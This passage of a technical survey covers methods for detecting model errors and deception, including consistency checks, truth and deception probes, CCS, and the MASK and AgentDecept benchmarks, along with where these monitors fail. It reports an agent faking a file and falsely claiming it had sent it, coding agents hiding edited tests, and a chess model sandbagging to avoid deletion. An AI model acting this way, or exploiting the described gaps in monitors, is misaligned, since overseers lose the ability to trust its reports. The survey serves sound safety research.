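$$s=(1-\lambda)\,s_1+\lambda\,s_2,$$

where $s_1$ comes from the first model's probe and $s_2$ from the second's. They chose the weight $\lambda$ that worked best on labelled validation data. They expected a second model to help because such errors seldom coincide. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently.

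Adding a probe on a second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93, an average gain of about 0.06. When the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. But when the second model is large, its probe alone achieves most of the gain. On science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own probe scored 0.825, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874, and the combination scored 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight $\lambda$ on its probe was 1, which ignores the first probe. Small second models give better evidence that combining views helps. Probes on two 3-billion-parameter models each scored about 0.81, slightly worse than the first model's own probe, but combining each with that probe raised the score to 0.84 and 0.85.

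### A model that nearly always agrees with itself

Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024 on questions with short factual answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested agreement on harder questions. In a graduate course, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1, 265,000 samples in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a maths competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

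The more a model's answers to a question agreed, the more likely the majority answer was to be right, but the link was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. Correlations were generally higher on AIME than on GPQA, probably because AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so two wrong answers rarely match.

On GPQA, agreement was least informative for the largest model, GPT-4.1. At least 80% of its samples agreed on 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong, compared with 52% of its majority answers overall. High agreement therefore gave an overseer almost no information about whether an answer was correct. Agreement was more useful when GPT-4.1-mini reasoned step by step. Its majority answers were wrong 42% of the time overall, but only 28% when agreement was high.

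Ding also ran a small check on newer models, with 48 GPQA questions and ten samples each. When agreement was high, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong 43% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 20% and Opus 4.7 36%. Opus's samples agreed with each other most, but it was less accurate than Sonnet. These error rates depend heavily on question difficulty, so a developer can't assume they hold for easier tasks. Opus got 58% of the questions right and had high agreement on 88%. If it had got 90% right with the same level of agreement, at most about 11% of its high-agreement answers could have been wrong.

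Some of the agreement was about an option's position, not its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content across orders only 35% of the time, and GPT-4.1's 56%. A few samples with the options in another order can expose this problem, which even fifty samples in the same order can't. Other errors persisted when the prompt changed. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, even though participants wrote their own prompts. Ding notes that a few of these questions may have wrong answer keys.

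Repeated sampling can still find unstable errors without labels or access to the model's internals. Its AUROC on these errors is 0.82–0.92, close to that of a trained probe. Farquhar and colleagues argue that unstable errors were a large share of the total in the models they tested, because semantic entropy outperformed a trained classifier that could also detect other kinds. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that self-agreement predicted correctness about as well as the model's stated confidence. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, with the same error rate.

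### Asking questions whose answers must fit together

An overseer can also ask different questions whose answers have a known relation. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this for models whose answers nobody can verify. In the paper's example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, though we can't tell which.

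They tested four such rules on forecasts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each rule, they scored violations from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong:

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Predicted totals never fall and records never get worse over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
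| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule, $P(A \mid B)P(B)=P(B \mid A)P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

When Fluri and colleagues asked a model exactly the same question four times, random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had found by rewording questions. Repeated sampling would therefore have missed most of the contradictions that rewording exposed.

Leela Chess Zero plays chess better than any human, but it also fails some of these tests. Rotating or mirroring the board shouldn't matter in the positions tested, yet it changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. Such failures were rare, though a search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many as random testing.

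Passing the tests is weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything, because one that answers "50%" to every question satisfies the first, second and fourth rules. Gorbett and colleagues' consistency floor for two models has the same weakness.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the approach to ten rules. They measured a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event probability $a$ and its opposite probability $b$, the violation is

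$$V=-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right),$$

which is zero when $a+b=1$. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a violation of 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but give 0.06, because the same gap matters more when a forecast is close to certainty.

Forecasters with fewer consistency violations were more accurate, and for some rules the correlation with accuracy was above 0.9. However, when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the contradictions, its accuracy didn't improve, and neither did its consistency on other rules. Both results make sense if stronger models are better at forecasting and at avoiding contradictions, because removing contradictions adds no information about the world. An overseer could use these checks to compare forecasters, but shouldn't expect to make one more accurate by removing its contradictions.

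More recent models still contradict themselves on simple logic. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tested models on 350 logic questions, each written in five versions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of the questions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 87% on this second measure, and o4-mini scored 97%. Changing a sentence to the passive voice rarely caused errors. Double negatives and contrapositives were harder for the models. A contrapositive turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

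These results also show that contradictions can often be false alarms. GPT-5.4-mini got at least one version wrong in 139 of the 350 sets, but got the original question wrong in only four. An overseer who took a mismatch as evidence against the original answer would almost always have been mistaken, because the model had usually got only reworded versions wrong.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. It raised GPT-5.4's score on nested negatives from 50% to 94% of sets, but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". All 119 of the model's "cannot be determined" answers to the "all" and "some" questions were wrong.

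Some changes to a question reveal more inconsistency than others. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to a claim being true and to it being false. For every model tested, the gap between their sum and one was larger than the change that rewording produced. The paper also warns that this gap measures consistency, not accuracy. Contradictions that appear only under pressure may instead be evidence of deception.

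### Asking the model to check its own answer

Having a model judge its own answer changes the task as well as the wording. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) found that even the best models of the time often rejected answers they had generated, or accepted answers that conflicted with them. A question can have many right answers, and *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) notes that a generator has to divide its probability among them. The model therefore disagrees with itself when it generates an answer that it rejects as a validator, but not when it merely gives a right answer a low probability.

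Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models learn to verify a fact before they can state it. The researchers taught invented facts to eight open models and tested them throughout training. When training moved on to other facts, the models lost the ability to state the earlier facts before they lost the ability to verify them.

The same gap appears in newer commercial models. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. At these rates, if it generated 100 scores and then checked them, it would accept 40 of the 50 right scores and 6 of the 50 wrong ones, so 87% of the scores it accepted would be right.

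That calculation assumes that the model rejects its own wrong answers as readily as the ones the researchers invented, but Jin and colleagues' results on medical images suggest otherwise. If GPT-5.4's odds of accepting a wrong score rose by the same factor as in that study, 2.3 to 8.5, when the score was its own, it would accept 12 to 27 of its wrong scores, and only 60–77% of the scores it accepted would be right. The tasks were very different, so this only illustrates how much shared errors could reduce the value of a self-check.

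A self-check can also miss out-of-date facts. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new version of a fact, the models stopped generating the old answer but still accepted it as correct, along with the new one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed traces of this. They were worse at rejecting a wrong chart position for a song if the song had held that position a week earlier or later. More reasoning effort didn't close the gap between generating and verifying, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

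An overseer can partly guard against this by asking about rival answers separately. In the basketball example, if the model's verdicts on the right score and a wrong one are independent, it accepts only the right one 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, both 10% of the time, and neither about 18% of the time. A single "yes" is therefore weak evidence until the overseer knows whether the model would also accept the alternative.

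## What does a gap between a model's output and its activations mean?

A self-check can fail because the same model writes both the answer and the check. Someone with access to the activations can instead train a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, then compare the probe's classification with the model's answer. The two may differ because the probe has learned something other than truth, and even a good probe can differ from the answer for reasons unrelated to dishonesty, so a disagreement alone doesn't show that the model knows the truth and is hiding it.

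### How a truth probe works

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, trained their probes in a typical way:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and pair them with right and wrong answers.
2. Run each pair through the model and record its final activations.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from those activations whether the answer is right.
4. For a new question, score each possible answer and rescale the scores so that they add up to one.

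In one illustration, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20. A probe that reads the model's activations for the answer "yes" gives that answer a 0.1 chance of being right.

Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell arguments for wrong answers from arguments for right ones. The probes were near chance in the early layers, did best about two thirds of the way through the network, and then got slightly worse. A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but not that the model uses it to choose its answer.

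### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe using a consistency check instead of labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), writes each yes-or-no question in two versions, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". Exactly one version is true, so a truth probe should give them probabilities that add up to one.

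CCS first subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply learn which word came last. It then looks for the probe $p$ with the lowest average value of

$$L=\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalises a probe that avoids contradiction by assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

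Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (corrected for favouring one label) and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage the model to answer wrongly too. Only UnifiedQA's accuracy fell much, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

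CCS has the swapped-label problem because exchanging a probe's true and false labels doesn't change its loss. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) raises the more serious objection that the CCS loss can't distinguish a perfect truth probe from a probe for any property that divides the questions into two groups. For example, suppose a probe gives $x^+$ a probability of 1 and $x^-$ a probability of 0 if the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero, as they are for a perfect truth probe, and the loss is the only criterion CCS uses.

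The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell the two words apart, with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned to detect her opinion.

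A model may represent what a character believes as well as what is true, and both reverse when we negate a statement, so consistency alone can't separate them. Consistency may also contribute little to CCS's performance, because a simpler method that finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most is about 97–98% as effective. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured AUROCs of 0.54–0.85 for CCS and 0.80–0.94 for probes trained with labels.

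### Three kinds of gap

Liu and colleagues used labelled probes to ask why output and activations disagree. They studied two early language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and short factual claims (CREAK). For each question, they compared the probability that the output gave to the right answer with the probability that the probe gave it. Sorting both into low, middle and high gives nine cases:

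| | Output confidently wrong | Output unsure | Output confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confidently right** | Confident contradiction | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
| **Probe unsure** | Confabulation by the model | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| **Probe confidently wrong** | Agreement | Confabulation by the probe | Probe error |

In *confabulation*, one view is confident and wrong while the other is unsure. *Heterogeneity* means the two views do well on different questions. Liu and colleagues label the confident contradiction in the top left "deception" to match earlier work, but they don't claim the models intended anything.

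Most gaps were confabulation or heterogeneity. Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, where probe errors were common too. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. The probe's confidence predicted its accuracy much better than the output's confidence did, which explains much of the probe's advantage.

Since the views did well on different questions, Liu and colleagues averaged their probabilities, with a weight that they chose on 500 separate examples from each dataset:

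| Dataset and model | Output | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | No gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | No gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Combining the views helped in four of six cases, but the gain was less than a percentage point except on SciQ. The combined error rate is also an upper limit on how often both views prefer the same wrong answer, because their average would then prefer it too. For GPT-J on SciQ, that limit is 9.5%, while the probe alone was wrong 11.4% of the time. The output therefore disagreed with the probe on at least a sixth of the probe's errors, and possibly many more.

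The probe had an unfair advantage because it learned from many labelled examples and the model had none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on right answers, its output beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. They used only one prompt format per experiment and thought a better prompt could change the results, especially on CREAK.

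### What newer models have shown

Later work explains how a bad prompt or threshold can make a model seem to have hidden knowledge. A language model scores every candidate word before it picks one. Villuri and colleagues found that the small model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic questions always scored "yes" above "no", but the margin tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. This margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the probe, so most of what the probe found was already in the output scores.

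The model's threshold was 4.6 standard deviations from where it should have been. Moving it raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on types of argument that Villuri and colleagues had not used to set the correction. Putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, comparing the margin with a probe can therefore help to find the reason:

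| Margin between output scores | Probe | Likely problem | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates right from wrong | Also does | Misplaced threshold | Correct the threshold or the prompt |
| Doesn't | Does | The verdict doesn't reach the output | Read the activations |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | The model hasn't worked out the answer, as far as a linear probe can tell | Neither |

Villuri and colleagues found the last case when they described a walk on a grid and asked where it ended. On long walks, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58. A misplaced threshold could also explain the CREAK results, where both models' outputs were close to 50% accurate, but Liu and colleagues didn't report a measure that would show whether it does.

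The gap seems larger when a model has to recall a fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who someone's spouse is, from three models with 7–9 billion parameters. They measured how often a score ranked a right answer above a wrong one. A probe did better than every score based on the output probabilities, by a relative margin of 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added it to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer.

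The size of the gap depends on the kind of question. *The Confidence Manifold* compared a probe that reads Qwen2-7B's activations with asking the model whether an answer was true. On three standard datasets, the model's own judgment had an AUROC of 0.93–0.95 and the probe 0.91–0.97. On TruthfulQA, the model's judgment scored 0.48 and the probe 0.93. The paper attributes this gap to the model confidently asserting popular misconceptions, so that its output reflects what it believes, whether or not that is correct. If so, the probe's high score on TruthfulQA isn't evidence that the model knows better, because the probe may have learned from its labels what popular misconceptions look like.

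Comparing activations with other kinds of output gives weaker signals. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) tries to detect flattery of the user by measuring how far a truth probe's verdict differs from the model's written explanation. Its method had an AUROC of 0.55–0.74, compared with 0.41–0.50 for methods based on word probabilities. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that a probe could detect from activations when a calculation was using a corrupted intermediate step, even though the model's stated confidence didn't reveal it. But detecting the corruption didn't mean that the probe could predict what the model would do next.

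Combining views still helps a little. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked models whether their own answers were true. They then trained two detectors together, one that reads the activations behind the answer and one that predicts when the model's judgment of that answer is mistaken. The training used the fact that the answer and the judgment are either both right or both wrong if the model approves the answer, while exactly one is right if the model rejects it. This raised the activation detector's average accuracy by 0.9–2.1 percentage points across four models, about as much as Liu and colleagues had gained on SciQ.

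### Probes for deception

A truth probe asks whether a statement is false. A *deception probe* asks whether the model is trying to mislead, which could distinguish a lie from a mistake. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built an influential one in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe its training:

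1. Take a simple factual statement and make it the model's reply.
2. Put it after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, then after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations for every word or part of a word in the reply except the last five, so that the probe sees "The blue whale is the" but not how the sentence ends.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model had.

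The reply is the same in both cases, so only the effect of the instruction can distinguish them. The probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test, but it also flagged fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues repeated the recipe on Gemma 2 9B, and the resulting probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. On one set of lies under pressure, it scored 0.374, worse than guessing. They then wrote other pairs of instructions, including pairs for 16 kinds of deception such as bluffing and concealment. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they used the test results to choose. When they tested the 16 probes on new examples of known types, the matching probe beat the original in 12 cases.

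An example from Natarajan and colleagues suggests why the original probe fails. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson, told to protect the company's reputation, truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies did not. The researchers suspect that the original probe responds when a model departs from what its role calls for.

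*Liars' Bench*, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, tests this kind of transfer more widely. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. In one dataset, models claim to be human. In another, they give wrong answers to questions about biological or cyber weapons, and in a third they deny knowing the answers to such questions.

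These denials show how badly a probe can transfer. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on other kinds of deception and tested them on Mistral Small. On the denials, most had AUROCs of 0.12–0.16, so they usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Reversing the verdicts wouldn't solve the problem, because at the deeper of two layers it would raise one probe's AUROC on the denials from 0.13 to 0.87 but lower its AUROC on another dataset from 0.84 to 0.16. A probe trained on part of the denial dataset reached 0.94–0.95.

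Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Lies* that even a high score on these denials can mean little. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe scored 0.11 at layer 20 and 0.94 at layer 40. But the model said "I do not know" in nearly all of the lies and claimed to know in most of the honest replies, so a rule that looks only for a denial scored 0.92 without reading any activations. Some random directions in the activations also scored over 0.92. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies.

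To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They built a detector by adding a denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, then taking the difference in average activations between the two sets. The detector scored 0.79 on the identical replies, while the upper limit for random directions was about 0.73. The result also held on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, for which they had only 34 lies. Some of the signal may still come from the questions, which differed between the lies and the honest replies.

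Transfer is difficult partly because many directions can fit the same training examples. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe, removed its direction, and trained another. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in larger ones. Each training set may favour a different direction, and some of those directions may reflect wording or topic.

Asking the model can also work better than using a probe. In the 2026 lie-detection competition Aletheia's Quest, the winner of the track that allowed access to activations based its scores on the suspect model's own judgment of its transcript. Al Zami and colleagues entered none of their methods, but they calculated that an ordinary deception probe would have ranked fifth out of 30 on the datasets they could read.

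### Reports by tool-using agents

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested deception in work closer to the coding example. Agents carried out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. The 477 versions of these tasks put some pressure on the agents, such as a broken file or a conflicting order from an authority. One agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and reported that it had forwarded the printable label.

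A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. Among the runs on which it reached a verdict, it judged 24.8% deceptive for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5.

Zhang and colleagues then trained probes on these judgments, plus some synthetic dialogues. They couldn't record the activations of closed models, so they fed the transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations instead. The probes therefore measure how a second model represents the agent's behaviour, and they can't show whether the agent's own activations contained anything missing from its transcript.

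On runs by Gemini agents, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 56.8% when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and all of them at 5%. AUROC can be high while the catch rate is low because a lie that scores higher than 98% of honest cases contributes to a high AUROC, but a threshold that only 1% of them exceed still misses it. Runs averaged 16 turns, so an honest run also has many chances to trigger a false alarm.

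The coding agent's report would be a harder case, because it misleads by what it omits. Of the 39 deceptive Gemini runs in this test, only two involved no false claim, which is too few to show whether a probe can detect omissions.

### A control for being wrong

A detector that separates lies from honest answers might only be detecting wrong answers. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to rule this out by comparing three conditions in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which have 117 and 345 million parameters:

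- a model trained to answer correctly, and to answer wrongly when the prompt contains a trigger, here without the trigger
- the same model with the trigger
- a "naive liar", trained only on the wrong answers

The naive liar and the model with the trigger give the same wrong answers, but only the model with the trigger also learned the right ones in training. If their activations differ, the wrong answers alone can't explain the difference.

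The main measure is *residual rank*. Put the activations at one layer into a table $H$ with a row for each token, and let $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ be its singular values, which measure how much of the table lies along each of a set of independent directions. Then

$$RR(H)=1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i\sigma_i}$$

is the share left over after the eight largest. In GPT-2 small, its average across layers was 0.076 for honest answers, 0.077 for the naive liar and 0.165 for the model with the trigger. Nyoma also measured instability across layers by decoding the upper layers into words and counting how many different words came out on top. In GPT-2 small, this separated triggered answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.92, and from the naive liar's with 0.97.

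The control shows that wrong answers alone don't produce these differences, but the trigger itself may be the cause. Only the deceptive condition has the trigger in its prompt, and residual rank depends on prompt length. A table with eight rows has at most eight singular values above zero, so its residual rank is always zero. If all the singular values were equal, residual rank would be 0.20 for ten tokens and 0.33 for twelve. Real singular values are far from equal, but a few extra tokens could still matter in prompts this short. A fairer control would include the trigger in the naive liar's prompt too.

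In a later test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma matched prompt lengths by adding repeated filler to the honest prompts. The difference shrank, but lies still scored higher, at 0.238 versus 0.179 for honest answers. However, repeated filler probably adds less variety than the role-play instructions in the lie prompts, and this test had no naive liar. In the same model, invented answers also had a higher residual rank than honest ones, so the measure may partly reflect uncertainty.

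The control also assumes that the naive liar hasn't learned the truth. But GPT-2 may have learned some of the facts before this training, and the training may not have erased them. The triggered model's wrong answers may be a trained reflex, which some researchers would not call deception.

Across three larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters, residual rank was higher for the lie than for the honest answer in all 92 pairs. But those lies came from role-play instructions, and the method identifies a lie by comparing two answers to the same question, so someone with only a single report can't use it.

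### Why a probe is not an independent witness

The output is itself a reading of the activations. When a model chooses between "yes" and "no", the margin between their scores is

$$m=u\cdot h_L,$$

where $h_L$ is the list of activations at the last layer and $u$ is a list of weights that the model learned in training. A linear probe on that layer computes $w\cdot h_L+b$. The two views read the same numbers with different weights, and if $w$ points in the same direction as $u$, they can differ only in their thresholds. Villuri and colleagues found that, in a model with 4 billion parameters, the model's own direction separated valid from broken conclusions as well as the best probe direction did.

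A probe on an earlier layer reads a state that the model then uses to compute its output. If something goes wrong after that layer, the probe's reading may still be correct, in which case the gap between it and the output reveals the error. But a mistake already present at the probe's layer can make both the probe's reading and the output wrong.

Labels are the only thing a probe has that the output lacks. They bring in information from outside the model, which can help the probe recognise a misconception that the model repeats. But the probe also learns the labels' mistakes. *AgentDecept* trained its probes on a Gemini model's judgments and then used the probes to assess Gemini agents, so they may miss the same misleading reports as that judge, and the test scores wouldn't show it. CCS avoids this by using no labels, but then nothing in the training ensures that the probe tracks truth.

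A developer who wants a probe to detect edited tests would therefore need examples from the agent's own work. These examples should include reports that hide an edit, reports that admit one, and reports on legitimate edits, all worded as similarly as possible. Otherwise the probe may learn to recognise any mention of a test file. The developer would also have to keep the probe out of the agent's training, because training against it could change the activations it reads.

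## Does a contradiction between a model's own statements show deception?

A truth probe requires access to a model's activations. An overseer without that access can still look for lies by asking the same question twice, once when the model has a reason to mislead and once when it doesn't. Conflicting answers may reveal a lie, but they can also have other causes.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

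*The MASK Benchmark* contains 1,500 tests of this kind, each about a proposition with a settled answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A test has three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt that creates pressure to lie, and record its statement.
2. Ask about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the replies fit together, treat them as the model's belief. Otherwise, record that it has no belief.
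3. Have another language model identify the answer that each reply commits to, then compare those answers with a program.

Comparing the belief with the known answer measures accuracy, and comparing the statement with the belief measures honesty:

| | Statement matches belief | Statement contradicts belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief is true** | Honest and accurate | Lie |
| **Belief is false** | Honest mistake | Lie, even if the statement happens to be true |

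A contradiction from a model with no consistent belief doesn't count as a lie. Neither does an evasive reply, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect honesty score.

In early 2025, the share of lies on the benchmark ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, though those models are now out of date. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A test of factual knowledge would therefore have been a poor guide to which models lied, so honesty needs its own test.

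A coding agent that edits a failing test is hard to fit into MASK's design. The proposition would be "the code passes the tests as the developer wrote them", and the pressure comes from the task itself. But the agent reports only that all tests pass. MASK covers false statements, not omissions, so a strict judge could mark the report as evasive and record no lie.

It is also hard to establish what the agent believed when it wrote the report. If the overseer gives the same model the history of changes in a fresh context, a "no" shows only that the model can recognise the problem in that material.

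### Other reasons for a changed answer

Chance is the simplest alternative to deception as an explanation. Suppose a model gives its less common answer to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time, with or without pressure. One neutral answer and one answer under pressure will then differ 18% of the time. Repeating the neutral question helps, but even when three neutral answers agree, a single answer under pressure will contradict them about 10% of the time.

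An overseer can estimate the effect of chance by counting the answers that change in the direction opposite to the pressure. Suppose that mentioning the user's opinion moves 180 answers towards that opinion and 60 away from it. If chance changes are equally common in both directions, they account for about 60 of the 180. Chance doesn't explain the other 120, though the overseer can't tell which of the 180 they are.

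A changed answer may also be a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, a learned habit is more likely. Similarly, a model's strategy for deceiving a listener should depend on what the listener believes, so a changed answer that depends only on the cue is more likely to be a reflex.

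Sometimes the model is playing a role. One MASK prompt casts it as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether classified documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but began its reply with "I snap to attention" and described the character's face and voice. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone, any more than a novelist is. When they asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would. But the question itself may have prompted that suspicion, so these answers don't show what Gemini represented when it wrote the original reply.

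Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. If a model keeps making a claim after being told to stop role-playing, it may believe the claim rather than be lying.

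In a similar check, MASK asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers in a way that removed the pressure to stay in character, and the replies agreed with the benchmark's honest and dishonest labels 83.6% of the time. This suggests that pressure often left the model's underlying belief in place, but the check can't distinguish lying from playing a role, since a model playing a role would also admit that its false answers were false.

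A later admission is also weak evidence of an earlier intention. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. A model is told to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number. If the model always picks its most probable word until that question, its internal state is identical in every run. Random sampling can still make it answer "7" in one run and "3" in another, so it can't have settled on those different numbers beforehand. A model could likewise compose its account of why it lied only after being asked.

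### A detector trained on contradictions

Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to recognise its own lies. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. In one setting, a model playing chess learned that its developers would delete it if its rating went above a limit, and then chose the wrong move. Others involved factual lies, flattery, role-play and misleading explanations.

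They then trained Gemma 3 models to answer the question "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts, using half the types of lie for training and the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types included in training, but was only 0.70–0.75 on new types, barely better than asking an untrained model. A detector trained on false denials of ability also worked on deliberately bad chess moves, but one trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. The detectors seem to have learned what lies look like in particular settings.

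We would expect this if Smith and colleagues are right that such datasets mix different behaviours. Flattery may be a reflex, and role-play may involve a character's beliefs. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels, it changed about a quarter of them overall, but 46% of those for cases where models judged text presented as their own. A detector trained on these labels could learn to spot agreement or a change of role without learning anything about deception.

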